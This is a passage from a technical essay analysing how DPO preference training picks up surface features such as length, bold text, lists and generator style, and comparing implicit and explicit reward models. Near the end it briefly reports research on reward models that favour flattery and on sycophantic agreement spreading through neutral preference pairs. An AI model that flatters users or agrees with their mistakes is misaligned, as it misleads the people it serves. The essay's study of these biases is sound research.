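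Moya and colleagues do not ask what kind of labelling would produce the cancellation, so the argument in the next four paragraphs is not theirs, although it uses their equations. Suppose the surface weight is zero. The equilibrium then requires $\Sigma_{cc}\tilde\theta_c=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu_c$ for the substantive features and $\Sigma_{sc}\tilde\theta_c=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu_s$ for the surface ones. Solving the first equation for $\tilde\theta_c$ and putting the result into the second gives the condition

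$$\mu_s=\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$$

The right-hand side is how much longer one would expect the winners to be, given only how much more correct they are. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Inverting $\Sigma$ block by block gives the surface weight in general:

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\right)^{-1}\left(\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\right)$$

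The last bracket combines mean bias and leakage into the part of the winners' extra length that correctness does not explain. In the top row it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and dividing by 1 − 0.16 gives 0.12. The surface weight is therefore zero exactly when the surface feature adds nothing to a linear prediction of the label from the substantive features.

Now suppose that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and score answers by substantive features alone, with weights $a$. Take the two answers in a pair in any order and let $D$ be the difference in their features. The probability that the first answer wins, minus the probability that it loses, is $\tanh(a^{\top}D_c/2)$, or roughly $a^{\top}D_c/2$ when the answers are close in quality. Averaging over pairs gives

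$$\mu_c\approx\tfrac12\Sigma_{cc}\,a,\qquad \mu_s\approx\tfrac12\Sigma_{sc}\,a$$

and these satisfy the condition. The middle row of the table is this case with $a=1$. The winners there are longer on average, and length correlates with correctness, but the model ends up ignoring length. The result does not depend on small margins either. The exact DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the real ones, which happens at $\beta\tilde\theta=(a,0)$, provided the pairs vary enough to tell the features apart. This is the consistency property mentioned earlier.

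So the exception covers a whole class of labellers. When people choose between answers in the way just described, the resulting $\mu$ always satisfies the condition, although a $\mu$ picked at random almost never would. Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory requires only the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, not Bradley-Terry labels. But they also assume that people's preferences ignore surface features, and adding Bradley-Terry noise to that assumption leads to the exception. If the labels in use follow the same rule, the best model for the new pairs is also the same, so the shift part of the error is zero.

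Moya and colleagues' simulations with linear models mostly fit this reading. In one, they drew the feature differences from a normal distribution whose mean they set directly, with no simulated annotator, and the surface weights rose towards the value the formula predicts. In another, the simulated annotator's choices depended on the surface features, and the model learned those features. In a third, the annotator's choices depended only on substantive features, which correlated with the surface ones. The surface weights overshot the predicted value and then fell, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that grew too large for the approximation to hold.

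Another simulation is hard to reconcile with the exception. According to its listed settings, the labels again depended only on substantive features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the surface features. But when Moya and colleagues reversed the surface features, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. They limited the overall size of the weights, which could have kept some weight on surface features, but this limit alone should have left accuracy above chance if the features were otherwise as described. They don't discuss the discrepancy, which may come from a detail of the set-up missing from the listed settings.

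### Why real data may not meet the condition

The exception fails most obviously when annotators like the surface feature. People who give length a weight of 0.24 and correctness a weight of 0.90 would produce the averages in the top row of the table. DPO then recovers their preferences accurately, and more data only makes the estimates more certain. The labels are arguably at fault, but annotators may not be able to produce much better ones. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* notes that nobody can directly observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after a careful or hasty inspection. If a careful inspection still misses some errors in well-presented answers, the labels will slightly favour good presentation even when annotators try to ignore it.

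Labels that depend only on quality can also fail the condition if the model represents quality poorly. Suppose people choose by correctness alone, as in the middle row, but the model's measure of correctness has a correlation of only 0.8 with actual correctness. Length still has a correlation of 0.4 with actual correctness. The averages become $\mu=(0.4, 0.2)$, the cross-moment becomes 0.32, and the weights are 0.37 for the model's measure of correctness and 0.08 for length. Length now contains information about correctness that the model's measure misses, so using it improves the predictions. The model will make systematic errors only if it is later given pairs in which length and correctness are no longer related in this way.

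It seems likely that language models often represent surface features better than they represent quality. For example, whether a long proof is valid can depend on a single step, and a small model may represent that step badly while representing headings well. A stronger model could therefore learn from the same dataset to rely less on surface features, because it can represent quality better.

Pairs built from two different generators break the condition more severely. In the Olmo 3 reasoning data, the larger model's answer was the chosen one even when both answers were right. Take the extreme case in which some stylistic marker appears in every chosen answer and in no rejected one. Its difference is 1 in every pair, so its average and its average square are both 1, and its average product with correctness is simply the average difference in correctness, 0.5. The equations are then

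$$\tilde\theta_c+0.5\,\tilde\theta_s=0.5,\qquad 0.5\,\tilde\theta_c+\tilde\theta_s=1$$

The solution puts a weight of 1 on the marker and 0 on correctness. Correctness alone helps predict the label, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the marker. In the linear approximation, the weight on correctness rises at the first step and later falls to 0.

Some real datasets may come close to this, such as the mathematics pairs in which Curci and colleagues could identify every chosen answer from its formatting. But Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose after DPO on pairs from two fixed generators, so the prediction that substance ends up with no weight cannot be right for that model. The linear approximation is unreliable when one feature predicts every label. The exact loss then has no minimum, and the weights would keep growing for as long as training continued, so the result depends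 heavily on when training stops. Olmo 3 may also have no features that separate style from ability as cleanly as the example does, in which case making its text more like a 32-billion-parameter model's may involve reasoning more like one.

Finally, the pairs may not vary enough to separate the two features. If every valid proof had headings and no faulty one did, the two proofs in each pair would differ by the same amount in validity as in headings, and $\Sigma$ would have no inverse. Any division of the weight between validity and headings would fit equally well, as in the ten-nat example. Gradient descent would divide it equally if the model represented both features on the same scale. A few valid proofs without headings would in theory give the equations a unique solution, but so few would leave the estimate very noisy.

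### Two thousand pairs and 128,000 pairs

The main evidence that the problem also occurs outside linear models is the neural-network experiment mentioned earlier. Moya and colleagues gave each simulated answer a hidden quality $q$. They then generated ten substantive features, each equal to $q$ plus noise, ten surface features correlated with $q$, and one more surface feature, which they call a shortcut. A fixed random network mixed all of these together, so the network being trained had no direct access to any of them. They trained this second network, a small one that returned one score per answer, with the pairwise logistic loss that DPO uses. The experiment used no language model or text.

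The network's accuracy on pairs with the surface correlations reversed stayed near 25% across seven training-set sizes and five random seeds. Random guessing would score 50%, so relying on the surface features led it to the wrong answer in most of these pairs. With 50,000 training pairs, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the surface features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it.

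This result clearly shows that more data need not help, but it is unsurprising given the settings, because the shortcut measures quality better than the substantive features do on the training distribution. The noise in the substantive features has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the variation in quality. The noise in the shortcut has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the shortcut appears to contain quality multiplied by six. If the noise is independent across the ten substantive features, averaging them still leaves an error of about 0.32 in the estimate of quality, whereas the shortcut alone leaves an error of about 0.025.

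The experiment is therefore an extreme version of the case in which the model represents quality poorly. Any method that learns to predict the labels as well as possible would rely on the shortcut, and extra pairs would only provide more evidence that the shortcut works. The experiment does not show what happens when the substantive features are the clearer signal. Varying the two noise levels would have shown how much less noisy a surface feature has to be than the substantive features before the model relies on it, which seems more relevant to real preference data than the number of pairs.

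### Which features a model learns first

Even when the final surface weight is zero, a model relies on surface features early in training, because the first step is proportional to $\mu$, and $\mu_s$ is positive whenever better answers tend to be longer. How much this matters depends on how quickly the model learns each feature and when training stops.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied the speed of learning in a real language model, Llama-2-7B. They used an Anthropic dataset that has, for each persona, 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, Yes or No, and used DPO with Yes as the chosen answer for statements that fit. They trained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into probabilities for the next token, so the representation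 stayed fixed and the model was log-linear in its existing features.

Im and Li use "distinguishability" to mean the distance between a model's representations of statements that fit a persona and statements that don't. These representations were far apart for some personas, such as agreeableness, and overlapped more for others, such as subscribing to total utilitarianism. Across five personas, the loss fell faster and the weights moved further when distinguishability was higher. Im and Li also prove an upper limit on how far the weights can move in a given number of steps, and this limit rises with distinguishability. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that the weights move faster for easily distinguished personas, so the evidence for that comes mainly from the experiments.

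When a model learns several behaviours at once, they compete. Each behaviour has a difference vector, which runs from the average statement that doesn't fit the behaviour to the average one that does. Im and Li show that the first update is proportional to the average of these vectors. An update improves a behaviour to the extent that it points in the same direction as that behaviour's vector. If two vectors are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the first update improves the behaviour with the longer vector nine times as much, because that vector contributes three times as much to the update and each unit of movement along it produces three times the improvement.

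Im and Li tested personas that the model was supposed to learn, not surface features that stand in for something harder. Their result bears on the question only if surface features are easier for a model to distinguish than substantive ones. Headings and length are plausibly easier to distinguish than an invalid step in the middle of a proof, because they are visible across a whole answer. It is less obvious that they are easier to distinguish than relevance, since an answer to the wrong question may be very easy to recognise. Moya and colleagues cite work on ordinary classifiers that found a similar pattern, in which networks fit easy features early and learn harder ones slowly or not at all.

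The form of the loss helps to explain why the model might learn the harder features less well. If headings alone give a pair a margin of 3, the pair's training signal about algebra is only about a tenth as strong as it was at the start. Pairs with the headings on the faulty proof have a margin of -3, and their training signal nearly doubles. These exceptions eventually push the weight on headings back down, but a dataset may contain few of them.

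The two-feature example shows roughly how long this takes. In the middle row of the table, the final weight on length is zero. With the settings from the linear simulations by Moya and colleagues (β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.005), the small-margin approximation predicts that the weight on length rises for about 3,400 steps and peaks at 0.08, when the weight on correctness is 0.31. After 9,600 steps, the weight on correctness is 0.45, close to its final value of 0.50, but the weight on length has fallen only to half its peak. After 15,000 steps, it is still at a fifth of its peak. Slow convergence could also partly explain why the surface weights in their third simulation had not come back down to the predicted value.

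It is hard to tell from the loss that the model still favours long answers. The loss has completed 88% of its total fall by the time the weight on length peaks, and 99% after 9,600 steps. Someone who stopped training when the loss seemed to level off could easily end up with a model that still favoured long answers, even though the labels were not based on length and further training on the same data would have removed the preference.

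## Which surface features do trained models pick up?

Length is the best-documented of these features. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The chosen answers were only 5% to 8% longer, but after DPO the models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

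In a dialogue run with β at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's before training had covered a tenth of the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but answers kept getting longer for the rest of the two passes through the data. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learned to write long answers, which GPT-4 rewards, and then failed to learn harder features. This fits the earlier argument about which features a model learns first, although GPT-4's bias towards long answers makes the win rate an unreliable measure of when the answers were best.

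### From slightly longer winners to answers twice as long

One explanation is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution of the DPO objective, which magnifies weak preferences when β is small. Suppose people's choices imply a reward $r$ that rises by 0.1 for every 100 extra tokens. People would then choose the longer of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time if it had 100 extra tokens. With β at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the longer answer's odds against the shorter one by $e$, or about 2.7. With β at 0.05, the factor is 7.4. Park and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. The factor also magnifies the preference for correctness, as developers want, but an answer can keep getting longer after it is fully correct.

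Length can also enter through the way DPO computes the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

DPO scores an answer by summing log-probability changes over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms in the sum. If training makes every token in both answers more likely by 0.02 nats, a chosen answer of 300 tokens gains 6 nats and a rejected answer of 200 tokens gains 4. The margin grows by 2 nats, although the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two answers. The same shift narrows the margin on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen. The shift therefore lowers the loss only if chosen answers are longer more often than they are shorter, or if the length gap is larger when they are longer. At each step,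 the probabilities of ending and continuing the answer sum to one, so a model that makes continuing more likely will also write longer answers.

Park and colleagues directly tested the implicit reward for length bias. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward goes wrong outside its training data, much as an explicit reward model does.

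However, some of that correlation follows from the definition of implicit reward. When the trained model samples a token, the expected log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained and reference models at that point, which is never negative. A model's own longer answers therefore tend to get higher implicit rewards whatever it has learned. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured a divergence of about 0.033 nats per token after DPO on a small model. At that rate, a 400-token answer accumulates about 13 nats on average and a 200-token answer about 7. Comparing rewards for padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would be a better test of whether the model favours length.

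### Losses that take length into account

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the reinforcement-learning objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The result is the ordinary loss with one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin}+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The length penalty already accounts for part of the win when the longer answer was preferred, so those pairs change the model less than pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. In experiments, this kept answers close to the starting model's length. With β held fixed, the effect on win rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Win rates improved more clearly when β was lowered, which lets the model change more, and the penalty was used to hold length down. At the same average length as ordinary DPO with β at 0.5, win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

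If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and give length a weight of $a_s$, this loss is lowest when the model's weight on length is $a_s-\alpha$. In the earlier example, where people gave length a weight of 0.24, an α of 0.24 would remove the preference exactly. But if people ignored length and the winners were longer only because they were more correct, any positive α would teach the model to penalise length. The difference in average length between winners and losers is therefore a poor guide to how large α should be.

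Other losses divide by length. Curci and colleagues use a version that they credit to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training Llama models:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

When the reward is averaged over tokens, a uniform gain of 0.02 nats per token raises both answers' rewards equally, so it no longer widens the margin. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, also averages log-probabilities over tokens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this as directly addressing length growth.

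Averaging over tokens removes only the advantage of having more terms in the sum. If annotators prefer detailed answers, the model can still lower the loss by making elaboration more likely and early endings less likely. Averaging also gives more weight to each token in the shorter answer. In a pair with answers of 300 and 200 tokens, each token of the shorter one has 1.5 times the weight of each token of the longer one.

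### Length bias in recent experiments

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two ways to shorten answers in iterative DPO, where the model writes new answers for each round of training. A length penalty on the reward and the loss from Park and colleagues each had only a limited effect.

More recently, Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each comparison. Training lengthened the Qwen model's answers by 33% and the Llama model's by 22%. These increases are far smaller than the doubling in 2024, but the data and models differ too much to call this a trend.

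They also propose a loss that resembles the one from Park and colleagues, except that the extra term depends on whether an answer is "long" (has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer), and training estimates the coefficient instead of the developer choosing it. The table includes SamPO, another loss designed to counter length bias.

| Loss | Tokens, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Gap, 8B model |
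|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| Park and colleagues | 311 | 317 | −0.040 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 341 | 344 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

The gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on new pairs where one answer is long, minus its accuracy on other new pairs. Ferrara and colleagues want it near zero, and they take the negative values as a sign that the model has come to prefer short answers. But a gap of −0.04 shows only that the implicit reward predicts people's choices slightly worse when lengths differ, which would also happen if the model merely underrated length. Zero may not be the right target either, since answers of very different lengths may also differ more in quality and so be easier to rank.

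Preference labels cannot determine how much lengthening is right. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can add a constant to every annotator's bias towards long answers and subtract it from the reward for length without changing any predicted choice. Their method removes about half of DPO's lengthening, but someone still has to decide whether the other half is useful detail or padding.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

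In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether several judges and reward models favour particular formatting patterns. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs, each consisting of an answer that contained the pattern and a version with it removed, and recorded how often each judge picked the original. A judge indifferent to the pattern would pick the original 50% of the time.

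| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (explicit reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (explicit reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta (scored by implicit reward) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

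For every pattern, GPT-4 picked the version that contained it. Links are a doubtful case, since deleting one can remove something useful. The explicit reward models favoured bold type even more strongly than GPT-4 did, but differed on emojis.

Zephyr is the only model in the comparison trained with DPO, and its preferences only partly match its training data. In that data, 34.5% of chosen answers had lists, compared with 27.9% of rejected ones, but DPO left Zephyr indifferent to lists. Exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected answers, but Zephyr preferred answers with them 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe its biases as consistent with the dataset, which is true of links but hard to reconcile with the result for exclamation marks.

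A small number of biased pairs can create a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold type or lists from a dataset, then added pairs of otherwise identical answers in which only the chosen one had the formatting. Adding 0.7% of such pairs, at most about 500, raised an explicit reward model's preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, 0.14% raised it from 51% to 71.5%. But the filtering had left no examples of good plain answers beating formatted ones, so the added pairs were the only evidence about formatting. In ordinary data, thousands of other pairs would also have influenced the preference.

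Zhang and colleagues then used four of these reward models to label answers for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair. After training, all four DPO-trained models used more bold type and lists than before. One of the reward models was trained without biased pairs and showed almost no preference between an answer with a list and the same answer without it. Its pairs still led to more lists, presumably because lists were more common in the answers it scored highest, even though they didn't cause the high scores.

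Iterative DPO, which repeats the training in rounds, made the effect stronger. A model trained this way on 20,000 pairs used these patterns about as much as one trained on 60,000 pairs in a single round, and later rounds increased their use further. Each round gives the reward model new answers to score, including some with more formatting than before.

DPO does not always make a model format its answers more, even when people prefer formatted answers. In MultiPref, people preferred answers with Markdown to answers without it roughly 73% of the time, about as often as they preferred long answers to short ones. Yet Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8% in the smaller model and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the larger one, within the variation between training runs. They adjusted these shares for length, which excludes formatting that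 came simply from writing more. The implicit reward was still about 7 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in Markdown, which suggests that the models had learned something about formatting, though it had little effect on their answers.

A bias of similar strength had a much larger effect in another of their experiments. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured women's names by about 1 unit of score. DPO raised the probability of women's names from 50% to 96% in the small model and from 47% to 97% in the large one. DPO may have shifted the names so much more easily because a name is a single choice at the end of an answer, whereas headings and lists involve many choices that also depend on the content.

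DPO can also push a feature far beyond anything in the training data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three such headings and the rejected answer had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, it wrote 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the number was almost unchanged at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers without any comparison lowered the number to 4.4, so the increase came from the comparison, which favoured more headings without setting a limit.

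### Learning from the difference between two models

Geng and colleagues ran the headings experiment to illustrate their delta learning hypothesis, that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. The hypothesis suggests the inexpensive recipe described earlier for Olmo 3, which always chooses a larger model's answer over a smaller one's and uses no judge.

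Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. The same method also matched the original preference data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, at 55.0 against 54.8.

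Some of the gain may come from ordinary teaching by a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 3B is no better than the trained model on average, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the trained model's initial 31.2, so an improvement to 42.6 is not surprising. The gain in instruction following is harder to explain this way. The trained model rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as word limits, although Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0. Imitating Qwen's style would not obviously produce that gain either.

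Geng and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Its weights move, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the stronger and weaker teachers. This direction points partly towards the correct weights, because the stronger teacher is closer to them. The rest consists of the two teachers' errors. With thousands of dimensions, those errors rarely line up with the student's own, so they do little harm at first. In one of their examples, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

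The improvement in that example is small. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the student can reach about 80.2% according to the equations, and training for twice the optimal time erases the gain. Real pairs may do better because two models from one family probably share many errors, and shared errors cancel in the subtraction, as do shared habits of style. Habits that only one of the models has remain, and they point the same way in every pair.

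### When one pair of models writes all the data

Curci and colleagues studied this last problem. They started with a preference dataset built for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which used answers from many models and an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models, and did this for five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair data changed it by −0.14 points on average, with individual results between −0.88 and +0.67.

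Style may explain why reward accuracy during training was about 27% higher with single pairs, although benchmark scores improved less. The formatting classifier's results also suggest this. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo pair and 100% for a second pair that Curci and colleagues picked to show how extreme the problem can be. They don't report an AUROC for the judged data, so it is unclear how much less its formatting reveals about which answer was chosen.

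Length cannot be the whole explanation. The larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. In the two sets of OLMo pairs, it was longer in 48% and 44%, with a median length difference of at most eight characters. Training on either set still lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score. Curci and colleagues also used the length-normalised loss throughout.

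Those two results may also have arisen because DPO was making a better model's answers less likely. The rejected answers in both sets came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which scores 67.5% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, while the model in training scored 51.9%. The Gemma pair, whose rejected answers came from an even stronger model, also lowered the average, whereas both Qwen pairs, whose rejected answers came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues had already found that training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse, and they proposed the same explanation. It doesn't account for everything, because the larger-gap OLMo pair was the best or second-best single pair for each of four other models that Curci and colleagues trained.

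If style is the problem, using answers from more generators should help, because the preferred answers would not all share one model's habits. Curci and colleagues tested this on those four models. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Mostly the same generators, mixed | Nine generators | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
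| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

With nine generators, three of the four models did better than with single pairs. Most of the gain was in instruction following, which IFEval measures. With IFEval excluded, only the first two models improved on the single-pair average, and the other two did worse. Most of the nine generators were also new, and Curci and colleagues had ranked them by their scores on IFEval and two other benchmarks, so the data differed in more than diversity.

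Mixing mostly the same generators is the cleaner comparison, and it closed about a tenth of the average gap between single pairs and judged data. Mixing nine generators closed a little over a quarter. The first mixture may have done so little partly because each generator in it was always chosen or always rejected, so a model that could recognise the generators could still have identified every winner. Three of the nine generators were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. Even so, the number of generators leaves most of the judged data's advantage unexplained, and some of that advantage presumably comes from the judge picking the better answer.

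Curci and colleagues did not change the style of the answers while keeping their content fixed, so they have not shown that style caused the poor results. They say such a test would be impractical on a large and varied dataset. It would still be possible on mathematics problems alone, for example by rewriting both answers to each problem in one format and training again.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues gives some evidence against style as the main cause. They kept the Qwen 2.5 answers but replaced the size-based labels with GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's answer, and therefore its style, in about 20% of pairs, but the average score was 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size-based labels. GPT-4o may have favoured some of the same stylistic features, which would weaken this test.

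The two groups also trained different kinds of models. Geng and colleagues got their large gains on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had not yet had preference training. The models in the table above were finished chat models, except for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which is much smaller than Geng and colleagues' models. Olmo 3 improved with single-pair data at 7 and 32 billion parameters, while Curci and colleagues trained nothing above 8 billion. If the earlier argument about how well a model represents quality is right, a larger model may be better at extracting the difference in quality, but nobody has varied the size of the trained model with everything else fixed.

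### Agreement with the user

There is less direct evidence on whether DPO makes a model more agreeable. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a preference for flattery in LLM judges and explicit reward models. This preference could reach a DPO model through labels from such judges, but their experiments did not include that step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the DPO-trained Zephyr picked the version with an affirmative tone only 21% of the time, though an affirmative tone is not the same as endorsing a user's mistake.

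Models may learn sycophancy without biased labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* claims in its title that the habit can spread through pairs with neutral content. Single-pair data would allow this. If the larger model agrees with users more readily than the smaller one, agreement predicts the label just as a favourite phrase or a bold heading does, even though no annotator chose an answer for being agreeable.

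## Would a separate reward model avoid the problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same preference pairs as DPO and fits its explicit reward model with the same logistic loss. If agreement with the user predicts the label, it does so for both methods. A separate reward model could therefore help only if it learned something different from the same labels, or if reinforcement learning transferred what it learned to the language model more effectively.

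An explicit reward model might pick the better of two answers more often than DPO's implicit reward does. A language model trained by reinforcement learning might also give better answers than one trained by DPO. Most of the direct evidence is about the first possibility, how well each reward ranks answers.

### Two ways to score an answer

An explicit reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. At each token of the prompt and answer, the network produces a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. A language model multiplies this list by a matrix to get the next token's probabilities. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with a single vector $u$ and scores the answer as $u^{\top}h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the representation at the end of the answer. The implicit reward uses the probabilities instead, adding up how much the log-probability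 of each token in the answer has changed since training began.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same three models, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so neither kind had an advantage. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, but the gap was small. Under distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

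Those datasets differed in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied one at a time. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To vary the answers, they trained on a chat dataset and tested on its prompts with new answers, written by Llama 3 8B and judged by GPT-4. The explicit model did better in both cases.

### Ranking without writing

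A popular explanation for the gap is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers. The implicit reward comes from a model that also writes them, so training that model to favour correct answers might seem to require training it to produce them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this reasoning fails. The implicit reward measures the relative change in an answer's probability, and a tiny probability can increase many times over and still be tiny. They show that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of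 writing a correct answer, the trained model could achieve this separation with at most about a one-in-45-million chance of writing one.

They tested the argument on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. Each prompt described a network, the chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form one. On new networks, the implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for an explicit reward model. Yet the model behind the implicit reward wrote no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

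The difficulty of writing answers therefore cannot explain in general why implicit rewards rank them less well. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it could still explain why DPO produces worse writing than reinforcement learning, if DPO does. They also tested two other differences between the rewards, using explicit models that drew on the representations of every token and implicit models without a reference model, but neither difference explained the gap.

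### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how a training step on one pair affects the reward of another answer. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden representations fixed, so training changes only the vector $u$ in the explicit model and the final matrix in the language model.

Suppose the training pair has prompt $x$, chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. After one step, the explicit reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

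$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\,h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and $g$ is the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ from the DPO gradient, computed from the explicit model's scores. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. An answer's score rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. If the network represents a paraphrase much as it represents the original, the paraphrase's score rises almost as much, even if the two have no words in common.

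The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the representations just before the two tokens by a coefficient. If $\bar y_k$ is a token in the new answer and $v_j$ a token in the training answer, the coefficient is

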